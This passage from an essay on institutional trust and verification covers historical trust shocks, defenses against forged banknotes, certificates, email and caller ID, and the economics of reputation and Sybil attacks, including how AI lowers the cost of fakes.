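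Nobody knows how much First World War propaganda contributed to Americans' disbelief in reports of the Holocaust. Researchers have no comparison group of Americans who missed the earlier stories, and people had other reasons to doubt the reports, since the crime had no precedent and antisemitism was common. In 1943, Jan Karski, a courier from the Polish underground, met Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court. Frankfurter told Karski that he could not believe his account but was not accusing him of lying. He could not imagine the crime, so a more trustworthy source would not have convinced him.

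However large the loss of trust was, it hurt the Jewish organizations and Polish exiles who reported the murders, even though they had not written the propaganda of 1917.

In 1945 the Allies addressed the remaining doubt about the camps by producing many witnesses. General Eisenhower arranged for journalists and members of Congress to visit the liberated camps. At Nuremberg, prosecutors showed a film of the camps that opened with sworn statements that nobody had altered the footage, an early form of provenance. An army controlled access to the camps and a court judged the film, but the witnesses came from competing newspapers and both American parties, so people didn't have to trust any single witness.

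### Where people went instead

| Shock | Who was at fault | Who else lost trust | What people did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War propaganda | Governments and newspapers | Victims and exiles reporting real murders | Waited for more witnesses |
| Tuskegee | US Public Health Service | Doctors in general, among older Black men (disputed) | Saw doctors less often |
| Stasi informers | East German state | Other people and the institutions of reunified Germany | Socialized less and moved away |
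| 3G internet | Corrupt governments | Perhaps mainstream opposition parties | Voted for populists, in Europe |
| CIA vaccine ruse | The CIA and one doctor | Vaccinators and formal medicine | Turned to informal healers |

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), an earlier version of the East German study, found withdrawal from social life and more out-migration from heavily spied-on places throughout the 1990s and 2000s. In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populists gained them, while the vote share of other opposition parties did not change. Voters seem to have lost faith in established politicians as a group, including some who were out of power when the corruption took place.

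People mostly withdrew or switched to another authority, such as a healer or a populist leader. Verification that nobody controls did not become the main replacement in any of the five cases. The closest thing to a new checking system was in Germany, where from 1992 people could apply to read their own Stasi files and learn who had informed on them. But a federal agency held the files and decided what each applicant could see.

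This is weaker evidence against decentralized verification than it seems. Nobody in 1925 or 1972 could have built a public ledger or a crowd-checking system on a phone network. Bitcoin, the first successful blockchain, existed for most of the period the 3G study covers. But that study measured opinions and votes, so it would not have shown any change in how people checked facts.

### Which kind of shock is AI?

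AI mainly makes forgery easier rather than exposing misconduct by institutions. A fake video of the mayor is not evidence about whether the newspaper is honest or the courts are fair. All five historical cases involved real misconduct, so none of them can show how much trust people lose from easier forgery alone. Counterfeit banknotes and spoofed email are closer parallels in that respect.

AI can still become a revealing shock if it leads institutions to misbehave or helps expose their misconduct. If an editor publishes an AI-generated picture without checking it, readers who find out have good reason to trust the paper less. AI could also help reporters find suspicious patterns in thousands of city contracts. The 3G results suggest that such discoveries would lower trust in corrupt city governments and might raise it in clean ones.

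The combination that did so much damage in Pakistan, a real abuse followed by false claims, could also occur with AI. Suppose a court finds that the mayor took a bribe, and a forger then posts fake videos of nine more. Residents who would once have dismissed the videos now have a reason to believe them, and perhaps to suspect the council and the police as well. AI would make the videos easy to produce, but much of their credibility would come from the real bribe.

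Forgery can also weaken the effect of a true revelation, because the people it exposes can dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). If the Panama Papers leaked today and the politicians they named convinced the public that the documents were AI fakes, trust in those politicians would stay higher than they deserved. People usually predict the opposite, that trust will collapse.

### What the cases can predict

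The cases give some reason to expect that trust will fall more in some groups than in others. It fell furthest among people who already followed a rival authority, had real corruption to discover or, if Alsan and Wanamaker are right, saw themselves in the victims. A national average could therefore stay almost flat, as American trust in the news has since ChatGPT's launch, while trust falls sharply in some groups. The cases also suggest that honest institutions will lose trust because of the conduct of dishonest ones that resemble them.

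We can't use these five cases to predict how large the loss of trust will be. The 23% to 39% figure from Pakistan is a difference between districts after one scandal and an intense propaganda campaign, and there is no sensible way to convert it into lost newspaper readers. Five is also a very small sample, and these cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened. A scandal forgotten within a month would attract fewer historians and economists. The parts of these cases where trust held up, such as Pakistani districts with little Islamist support, help to correct for this, but only within shocks that researchers had already chosen to study.

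AI will be harder to study than any of these earlier shocks, except perhaps the wartime propaganda. The Guardian's story appeared on a particular day, and 3G reached some regions years before others. AI improves month by month and is available almost everywhere, so researchers will struggle to find people it hasn't affected.

Comparing institutions could help show why AI lowers trust. If AI does so only by making fakes easier to produce, trust should fall about as much for newspapers that have never published a fake as for those that have published several. If readers mainly abandon the careless papers, AI is exposing real carelessness, and the readers are right to leave.

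## What did societies build after earlier waves of forgery?

Around 1817 an English traveler stopped at a shop in Washington to buy gloves for half a dollar. The storekeeper would take a one-dollar note from a Philadelphia bank only at a 2.5% discount, but accepted one from Baltimore, which was a hundred miles nearer. The shop had no change, so he cut the Baltimore note in two and handed half back. Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* retells the story in a history of how Americans decided which of their many private banknotes to accept.

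Forged banknotes, emails and caller IDs show what people build when the main problem is forgery, whereas the Tuskegee study and the Stasi's spying were mainly problems of misconduct.

### Banknotes in the United States before 1863

The US federal government minted coins but left paper money mostly to banks chartered by the states. Each note was a bank's promise to pay gold or silver to anyone who brought it in. The number of issuers grew from about 250 banks and other companies in 1815 to 1,562 banks in 1860, the historian Stephen Mihm writes in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations* (2004). By then Americans were using more than ten thousand kinds of notes.

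Nobody could remember all the genuine designs, so a forger did not need to copy one well. Dillistin quotes an 1859 guide that counted nearly 4,000 fraudulent notes, of which only a little over 200 imitated a genuine design. Most of the rest began as real notes from failed banks. Forgers bought them for almost nothing, erased the bank's name and town, and printed those of a sound bank. One forger turned a Tennessee note into a New Jersey one but left the original picture of oxen and mules pulling wagons of cotton.

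Merchants relied on brokers, who bought distant banks' notes at a discount. From about 1820 newspapers regularly printed the brokers' prices, and periodicals called counterfeit detectors later added descriptions of known fakes. A shopkeeper looked up the bank, deducted the discount and compared the note with the listed fakes. One detector's entire advice on the Bank of New York's $50 and $100 notes was "Refuse All." Others advised holding a suspicious note up to the light, because erasing a name thinned the paper. The brokers both supplied the prices and bought the notes, so they could profit by making a sound bank look doubtful, but a shopkeeper who suspected this could buy a different list.

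The discount also reflected a bank's reputation. Gary Gorton's *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* found that notes from new banks sold at larger discounts than notes from established banks, and that the gap shrank as a new bank survived. The larger discount gave people more reason to test a new bank by redeeming its notes. Suppose a broker could buy $100 of an established bank's notes for $97, but $100 of a new bank's notes for $90. Redeeming the new bank's notes would earn $10 before travel costs instead of $3, so the bank would soon have to show that it could pay. Gorton argues that this is why "wildcat banking," in which banks print far more notes than they can redeem, was not a general problem.

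Part of the discount reflected the distance to the issuing bank rather than doubt about the note. In Pittsburgh in 1817, notes from Cincinnati sold at 5% below face value and notes from Louisville at 7.5%, a difference the English traveler attributed to the extra 150 miles. An essay from the Cato Institute attributes such discounts to laws that kept banks from opening branches, since holders could redeem a note in only one place. Canadian banks had branches across the country, so their notes were rarely far from a branch that would redeem them.

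Most people seldom met these problems. *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn, 2023) used records of notes held by banks and a small broker, and found that most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them and few traveled as far as 200. The stories of confusion come largely from travelers, while a farmer who used the notes of two or three local banks could learn what they looked like. Much of the checking may therefore have depended on familiarity rather than on printed lists.

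Courts decided who bore the loss when checking failed to catch a forgery. In 1819 the Bank of the State of Georgia accepted 98 of its own notes that forgers had altered from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100, and took 19 days to complain. It wanted $6,210 back from the bank that had deposited them. The US Supreme Court ruled for the depositor in 1825 because a bank must know its own notes. The Georgia bank kept a register of every note it had issued, and 23 of the supposed $100 notes bore letters that it had never put on genuine ones. The ruling gave issuing banks, which had the best records, a reason to check notes against them.

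### How well did private banknotes work?

Mihm reports that people at the time guessed that a tenth, a quarter or even half of all paper money was fake. The highest guess is hard to reconcile with the prices. If half of the notes were worthless and merchants couldn't tell which, a note should have sold for about half its face value, but in Dillistin's examples, notes from sound banks mostly sold at discounts below 10%. Either merchants could spot most fakes, or they expected to pass them on. A judge at the time complained that many people believed they had a right to pass on fakes.

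Weber (2014), in *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, finds that the notes made trade easier and that banks did not issue too many, but that counterfeiting was widespread, some banks failed to pay, and notes from different banks did not trade at equal value. Mihm thinks the system worked relatively well, because the country got the money and credit it needed to grow.

The Civil War, not forgery, ended the system of state bank notes. The Union needed money to fight, so in 1862 it began issuing its own notes, the greenbacks. Congress then created national banks, whose notes shared a common design and were backed by federal debt. In 1865 it put a 10% tax on the notes of state banks, which soon stopped issuing them. Because the tax forced the change, we can't tell whether people would have abandoned state bank notes by choice.

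*Real effects of supplying safe private money* (Xu and Yang, 2024) finds that small towns gained from better access to national banks in the 1870s. Every national bank had to accept the others' notes at face value, so a town near this network could trade more cheaply with distant places. An increase in access of one standard deviation raised the production of tradable goods by 15.1% or 6.2%, depending on the method. The lower estimate is safer because it uses only changes elsewhere in the network, which excludes any extra lending by a new bank in the town itself. However, these gains came from safer notes with a uniform value, and the study does not isolate the benefit of fewer forgeries.

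National notes gave the federal government a reason to protect them. The National Archives' *Follow the money* (2013) traces the Secret Service, founded in 1865, to the need for a police force that could cross state lines. Its agents photographed counterfeit notes and the people who made them, according to the American Numismatic Society's *The Beginnings of the Secret Service*. By the early twentieth century they had largely suppressed counterfeiting, though it must have helped that there were fewer designs to remember.

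Counterfeit detectors survived, and by 1890 the Secret Service was supervising one, the monthly Government Counterfeit Detector, which cost three dollars a year.

### Argentina's barter clubs

In 1995 some 30 Argentines began trading goods and services with one another (Valente, 2002, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network*). They paid in paper credits instead of pesos. These barter clubs spread as unemployment rose from 1998, then boomed around the end of 2001, when the government restricted bank withdrawals. A common estimate of their size in 2002 is about 2.5 million people, but Fernández Mayo's *El trueque solidario* puts it above seven million, which would be nearly one Argentine in five.

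This case most closely resembles the predicted move to decentralized systems, because the banks failed people and many of them joined a network that no bank or ministry controlled. Even here, distrust may not have been the main reason they joined. Someone who had lost a job and had no pesos would have found the clubs useful even if the banks had been sound.

The network began as a federation in which local groups issued their own credits, all in the same unit, as Saiag (2013) describes in *Considering monetary federalism from the Argentinian trueque (1995-2002)*. Two rival networks then centralized the issuing of credits, one from 2000 and the other from 2001, and the members who preferred local, democratic control regrouped in a separate network. Much of the growth and the collapse therefore took place under central issuers. In *El trueque argentino o la cuestión del federalismo monetario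 (1995-2002)*, Saiag treats the whole history as a conflict between local and central issuing.

The boom lasted little more than a year. Valente attributes the decline to inflation, speculation, shortages, counterfeit credits and members leaving. These causes reinforced one another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the members of a club hold 5,000 credits and offer 5,000 loaves of bread, so a loaf costs one credit. The organizers print another 5,000 credits for newcomers, forgers add 2,500, and half of the bakers leave. There are now 12,500 credits for 2,500 loaves, so a loaf costs five credits, compared with four if there had been no forgeries.

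Forgery may have done more damage than its effect on prices implies. A trader who can't tell good credits from bad may refuse all credits from outside the local club, as many American shopkeepers refused notes from distant banks. This would make the club safer from forgers, but it would lose access to most of the goods that made a national network attractive.

From 2002 the government paid a cash benefit to unemployed heads of households, the economy recovered, and most members left the decentralized currency and went back to the peso, the official currency that had failed them earlier. Neither an enforcement agency like the Secret Service nor a stricter barter standard followed.

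### Vouching for keys

Anyone who relies on digital signatures or encryption faces a problem like the shopkeeper's, because an attacker can offer a false public key as easily as a forger could print the name of a plausible bank. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, asks users to vouch for one another's keys. If Alice meets Bob and checks his passport and key, she can sign the key. Carol, who has never met Bob but trusts Alice's judgment, can then accept it. By default, GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, accepts a key signed by one person the user fully trusts or three the user partly trusts.

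This "web of trust" comes closer to decentralized verification than any other system here. Users choose their own trust anchors and may sign any key, and nobody can overrule them. It has worked for small groups whose members have a strong reason to make the effort, such as the volunteers who maintain the Debian operating system.

PGP's web of trust, in which users vouch for one another's identities, never spread widely. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and most of them failed. Even people who master the software must find someone to vouch for them and judge how carefully strangers check passports before vouching for others.

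The lack of any gatekeeper also became a weakness. PGP users shared keys through a network of servers that let anybody add signatures to a key and never deleted anything, which made the network hard for governments to censor. In 2019 attackers added tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two prominent developers, and GnuPG could no longer handle those keys. GnuPG's developers changed it to ignore other people's signatures on keys from these servers by default. Some developers started a new server that confirms each user's email address and leaves out such signatures. The new server made it easier to find a key safely, but its users had to rely on whoever runs it instead of on the web of trust.

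### DigiNotar and the public logs

Websites instead relied on certificate authorities from the start. In the mid-1990s browser makers began to include a list of accepted authorities, so users did not have to judge keys for themselves. But any authority on the list could certify any website, so an attacker only had to break into the weakest one.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. It became public in late August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser saw a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, so it could recognize false certificates for Google's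 sites, but other websites did not have this protection.

Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its websites, had to replace its certificates in a hurry.

Google engineers then designed public certificate logs, which they published as a standard in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include it, and a browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without such promises. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. If the owner is watching, an attacker can no longer use a false certificate secretly for weeks, though the logs can't prevent one from being issued.

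Hashes make it hard to alter the logs unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, so people who compare their copies of it would notice. About 30 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, because 30 rounds of pairing reduce a billion entries to a single hash.

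Through the logs, Google found a certificate for its own domain in 2015 that Symantec had issued without permission. Symantec was then one of the largest certificate authorities, much bigger than DigiNotar. Investigations uncovered more failures, and in 2018 Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system.

Anyone can now inspect the logs for signs of a bad authority, but the power to punish one belongs to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, because they decide which authorities their browsers accept. Website owners can switch authorities and keep their address, but the new authority must also be on the browsers' lists.

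### Email's forged senders

Email's designers let senders write any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. By the late 1990s spammers were exploiting this on a large scale. Volunteers and small organizations responded with shared blocklists of computers that sent spam. These lists resembled the counterfeit detectors in that a mail provider could consult whichever it liked, or none.

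Blocklists caused disputes about who had the right to call somebody a spammer. Spamhaus, which operates from outside the United States, runs the best-known lists. In 2006 a marketing company, e360, won an $11.7 million judgment against it in an American court after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. Years of appeals reduced the award to three dollars.

A blocklist identifies bad machines but not forged names. Engineers added three checks for that:

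- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. It checks a hidden return address, which can differ from the "From" line that readers see.
- DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. The domain's owner publishes the public key.
- DMARC tests whether a domain that passed one of these checks matches the visible "From" line. The owner can ask other providers to reject messages that fail.

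Domain owners publish their own keys and rules for authenticating email, so no central office has to issue a credential. Because publishing was left to the owners, many did nothing for years, and a provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have lost a lot of legitimate mail.

The largest providers ended the deadlock by requiring bulk senders to use all three checks. Google and Yahoo began doing so in February 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer service in 2025. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024. No law required senders to comply, but a shop that can't reach Gmail users loses much of its mailing list.

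The checks prove only which domain sent a message. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can pass all three. Providers therefore still rely on private judgments about each sender's reputation, and an honest newcomer has little recourse, as Nottingham noted of small mail providers.

### Telephone calls

Cheap internet calling made it easy to display a false number on somebody's phone. Many people responded by ignoring calls from unknown numbers. In a 2020 Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer them. This was free and needed no technology, but it also shut out legitimate callers, such as a hospital calling from an unfamiliar line.

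In 2019 the US Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to adopt a signature system called STIR/SHAKEN. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, notes that companies have been deploying it for about five years. The company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C usually means the call came from somewhere else, such as a foreign network. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block or label the call.

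In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share yet, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies. The share was 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Unsigned calls often pass through older equipment that can't carry signatures or come from companies that don't sign. TNS, a call analytics company, reported in February 2026 that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers.

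Many robocalls (automated calls, which can be legal) also arrive signed. TransNexus doesn't give the share, but its August figures allow a rough estimate. The table shows what they imply for 10,000 calls.

| Grade | Calls | Share that are robocalls | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 570 | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 800 | 7.8% | 62 |
| All calls, signed or not | 10,000 | 3.2% | 320 |

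About 138 of the 320 robocalls, or 43%, carry a grade. The true share of robocalls with signatures may be somewhat higher, because 54.8% of all calls arrive signed but the three grades cover only 47.5%. The estimate also assumes that the 3.2% robocall rate includes unsigned calls. If the estimate is roughly right, robocalls are nearly as likely as other calls to arrive signed. An A grade still halves the chance that a call is a robocall, from 3.2% to 1.6%.

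Figures for illegal calls look worse. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American phone companies, and its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. By the estimate above, only about 17% of all robocalls do. The two estimates cover different groups of calls, and the 48% comes from Numeracle, which sells caller identity services and so benefits from doubts about the existing grades. But a bankers' association also analyzed 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large companies, and more than half had an A or a B.

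The fake Biden robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary show how a call can be validly signed and still display a false number. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A-level attestation, relying on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The cryptography worked, but the signature proved only that Lingo had vouched for the calls.

Phone companies earn money from calls, so they have little incentive to refuse customers, and someone else has to remove careless companies. A Governance Authority set up by the industry makes the rules, and its chosen administrator approves phone companies and the 11 bodies that issue their certificates. The Governance Authority can revoke a company's access, but the FCC found that it had never permanently done so on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. Companies may appeal a revocation to the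 FCC, but none has.

The FCC had earlier declined to intervene in the Governance Authority's policies, but in May 2026 it proposed requiring the authority to vet companies more strictly, investigate complaints and report to the FCC every quarter. It also proposed to bar companies from accepting unsigned internet calls, which would make signatures required rather than just useful clues.

The effect of the signatures so far is unclear. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that the monthly total fell by nearly 24% from a year earlier. But the total for the first ten months of 2025 was slightly higher than in the same period of 2024, and better blocking or prosecutions could also explain the October drop.

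### Improvise, standardize, enforce

Defenses against forgery developed in much the same order for banknotes and email. People first improvised private defenses, such as counterfeit detectors and blocklists. Then came a shared standard, which a few powerful bodies later made others follow. This took more than 40 years for banknotes and about 25 for email. Telephones fit the pattern less well, because people's main improvised defense was not answering, and the law required the standard before anyone knew how well it would work.

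Websites fit only the last step. They had gatekeepers from the start, and the reform after DigiNotar made it easier for outsiders to check them. A system can therefore become easier to inspect while a few companies keep the power to exclude.

PGP and the barter clubs do not fit this pattern. PGP had a shared standard, but nobody could make the public use it, so it remained a tool for specialists. The barter clubs grew quickly and collapsed before any standard could stop the forgers. These were also the two most decentralized systems in the group, but two failures aren't enough to show that decentralization was the cause.

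The enforcers already controlled something that others needed: the power to tax, a popular browser, a billion inboxes or access to the phone network. Explaining why verification so often ends up with such bodies takes theory as well as history. The question matters for AI because Content Credentials also relies on a list of accepted authorities.

Public distrust played a smaller part than the prediction about AI would suggest. The need to finance a war ended private banknotes, and email providers acted partly because spam cost them money. Distrust was clearest with telephones. People stopped answering calls, and the response was a system under a federal regulator.

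| System | Who issues? | Who revokes? | Who settles disputes? | Can users leave with their records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State banknotes, before 1863 | Private banks | Merchants and brokers, by refusing or discounting notes | Courts | Yes, by redeeming or selling notes, often at a loss |
| National banknotes | National banks, under federal rules | The federal government | Courts | Barely, since a tax drove out rival notes |
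| Barter credits | Local clubs, later also central organizers | Clubs, by refusing notes | Clubs and organizers | No, credits had little use outside |
| PGP web of trust | Any user | The key's owner, or a signer who withdraws a signature | Nobody | Yes |
| Website certificates | Authorities that browser makers accept | The authority, or browser makers | Browser makers | Partly: sites can change authority but not avoid the browsers' lists |
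| Email checks | Domain owners | Domain owners, though large providers can refuse their mail | The receiving provider | Partly: owners can move a domain, but its reputation may not follow |
| Telephone signatures | Approved phone companies | The Governance Authority | The Governance Authority, then the FCC | Partly: callers can keep their number, but the new company must vouch for them |

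## What makes verification centralize or spread out?

Suppose 1,000 readers each want to vet the same 50 news sources, and vetting one source takes $2 worth of a reader's time. Together they spend 1,000 × 50 × $2 = $100,000, nearly all of it on repeating one another's work. Suppose instead that one certifier vets the 50 sources once, for $100, and charges each reader $1, which just covers the cost of serving that reader. The total cost is then $1,100. Even two readers would save by sharing a certifier, because the total would be $102 instead of $200.

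Checking a source takes almost the same amount of work no matter how many people use the result. This economy of scale tends to concentrate verification among a few specialists, even if readers don't trust them very much.

### What the $1,100 leaves out

The calculation leaves out error. Suppose the certifier and the readers each misjudge 5% of sources. Either way there are about 2,500 wrong judgments in total, but readers who work separately make different mistakes. About 950 of them would be right about any given source, so they could catch most errors by comparing their judgments. The certifier's customers share the same errors, so comparing judgments would not reveal them.

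It also leaves out the risk of capture. A dishonest source that expects to make $3 from each misled reader could offer the certifier almost $3,000 for a good rating, three times what the certifier earns in fees. A single certifier is also a single point of failure, as the break-in at DigiNotar showed.

A few competing certifiers would reduce all three problems cheaply. If five certifiers each vet the 50 sources and every reader pays all five, the total is $5,500, far below $100,000. Economies of scale are therefore a weak reason to have only one checker, even though they are a good reason not to check everything yourself.

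The case for centralizing verification is stronger when each check is expensive. If it costs a newspaper $10,000 to find out what happened at the mayor's dinner, 1,000 subscribers would each pay $10 for one investigation or $50 for five. A small city may be able to afford only one investigation.

### Reputation among traders

Merchants had to decide whom to trust long before certifiers existed. In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could keep some of the money and blame low prices. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used documents from a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and all stopped hiring any agent who cheated one of them.

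Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, gives the standard condition for trust based on repeated dealings:

b − τ ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × τ

Here τ is what an honest person earns each period, b is what the same person could get by cheating once, and δ is how much next period's income is worth compared with this period's. Suppose an agent earns 10 dinars a year, could steal 60, and has a δ of 0.9. Stealing brings in an extra 50 dinars now. If every merchant in the coalition then stops hiring the agent, the lost future business is worth 0.9 / 0.1 × 10 = 90 dinars, so the agent stays honest. But if only the victim stops hiring the agent, and the victim supplies a fifth of the business, the loss is just 18 dinars and stealing pays.

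Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used formal courts to enforce agreements with agents. Peter Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, summarizes the further objection that news traveled too slowly for the traders to punish cheats collectively.

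Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that shared reputation was particularly important among the Maghribis, whereas traders in Genoa relied more on law and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent. By Greif's count, the documents reflect thousands of agency relationships but fewer than six court records that might concern disputes with agents. In a longer version of the paper, Greif adds that Edwards and Ogilvie cite one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes.

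Despite the tone of their debate, the two sides partly agree. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts, and Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, accepts that courts and reputation generally both matter. The Maghribis are good evidence that reputation can support trade among people who know one another, but not that it can do so without courts.

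### What happens as the group grows

A merchant at a large medieval fair might never meet the same partner twice. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge, the law merchant, could keep such strangers honest. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats, the trader can complain and the judge can award damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but an unpaid judgment stays on record, and later partners who check will refuse to deal. A cheat therefore pays if the damages are smaller than the value of future trade.

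This is centralized record-keeping without coercion, and is much cheaper than having every trader tell every other trader about every deal. The model assumes that traders bother to ask, that the judge can establish who cheated, and that the judge would rather keep earning fees than take bribes.

Avinash Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models how large a community can become before its traders need outside enforcement to stay honest. The traders live around a circle. Distant partners offer more profitable deals, but traders meet them less often, and news of cheating is less likely to reach people farther away. Without outside enforcement, everyone is honest only if the circle is small enough. Beyond that size, only close neighbors can trade honestly, and as the circle grows further, they must be even closer to do so. Outside enforcement costs money but becomes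 worthwhile in a large community. Mid-sized communities can fare worst because they are too large for everyone to stay honest without enforcement and too small to justify paying for it.

The agent with a chance to steal 60 dinars would gain a net 50 and risk losing 90 in future business, so the theft is unprofitable only if partners who supply at least 56% of that business hear about it. Enough of them would hear in a village, but they might not in a chain of ports.

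Andolfatto (2019) describes a similar pattern in record-keeping in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, a conference discussion of Budish's work. Small societies have relied on shared memory of who gave what to whom, while large ones have delegated the record-keeping.

### When anyone can get a new name

The internet spreads news of cheating quickly, which should help large communities, but the news is tied to a name, and a cheat can often get a new one for free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random, eventually leave, occasionally make mistakes and can change names freely. It finds that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations, and that no other arrangement does significantly better.

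Requiring newcomers to earn trust makes it harder for cheats to start again under a new name, but it also burdens honest newcomers. A new local news site might have to publish accurate stories for a year before residents relied on it. AI probably makes the wait longer, because a fraudulent site can now fill its archive with plausible old stories in an afternoon. Established newspapers have already earned trust, so they face less competition when new names are easy to create and readers are wary of newcomers.

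One person can also use many names at once to outvote everyone else, which is known as a Sybil attack. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that an open system without a central authority can't prevent this under realistic conditions. Participants in the paper's model exchange messages but can't see one another, so two accounts can prove they are separate only by doing something together that a single party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computing puzzle within the same minute.

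The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much can pass as 1,000 people. If the attacker can solve the puzzle for each account at a different time, they can reuse the same computer to create unlimited accounts.

Vouching doesn't fix this. If newcomers need ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten fake accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that an open system would need three things:

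- Everybody has nearly the same resources.
- Everybody tests all the accounts at the same moment.
- Each newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants in the whole system.

Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, even though the model otherwise favors the defenders by assuming that messages are never lost and encryption is never broken.

The assumption that everyone has equal resources used to be fairly reasonable for human attention, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. A forum that judged accounts by their conversation therefore limited how many one person could run. AI removes that limit, because one operator's software can now hold thousands of sensible conversations at once.

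### An attack with 1,000 accounts

Suppose someone needs 1,000 convincing accounts to get a false note attached to the mayor's video, and would gain $2,000 if it worked. At $5 per account, the attack would cost $5,000 and wouldn't be worth trying. If AI cut the price to 5 cents, the attack would cost $50. (These prices are invented.) The platform could respond by deleting fake accounts or charging for new ones.

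| Defense | Accounts the attacker must create | Cost at $5 each | Cost at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Platform catches 90% of fakes | 10,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Platform catches 99% of fakes | 100,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Platform charges $4.95 per account | 1,000 | $9,950 | $5,000 |

To make the attack as expensive as it used to be, the platform would have to catch 99% of fake accounts, and it would also wrongly delete some real ones. A fee would have the same effect on the attacker, but a million honest users would have to pay $4.95 million in total.

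AI may not lower every part of an account's price. It can write the posts and draw the profile picture, but it can't issue a phone number or a passport. Platforms that ask for these have a defense that still works against AI, but it depends on a phone company or a government. Similarly, Douceur points out that systems that identify computers by their internet address or by a key inside the hardware depend on whoever hands out the addresses and keys.

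*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorts 90 papers, about half of which either recommend certification or offer no solution. *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes privately linking accounts above a certain reach to a legal identity, while small accounts stay pseudonymous. The proposal is a response to AI-made misinformation, so the AI fakery that is expected to decentralize verification is also an argument for government IDs.

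Reputation rules can also resist fake accounts without an issuer. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies rules that calculate reputations from who rates or trusts whom. If a rule is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on names, an attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts, and the copy of the most respected user will have the same reputation as the original. The proof assumes that the attacker can create accounts and ratings among them for free, and AI makes this assumption more realistic.

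An asymmetric rule calculates reputation from a particular user's viewpoint. Suppose a resident gives a friend 5 points of trust, and the friend gives a stranger 2. If the rule limits trust to the weakest link in the chain, the stranger's reputation with the resident can't exceed 2, however many fake friends the stranger invents. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses the same idea. It relies on attackers having few real social ties to honest users, which is less certain now that attackers can use software to befriend people.

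Some asymmetric rules are still vulnerable. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) identifies especially profitable attacks and proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. Even a perfect rule would have a political drawback, because the starting users are a trust anchor and someone has to choose them. If each resident starts from their own friends, nobody controls the result, but the mayor's supporters and opponents may get opposite answers.

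### The price of a ledger without an owner

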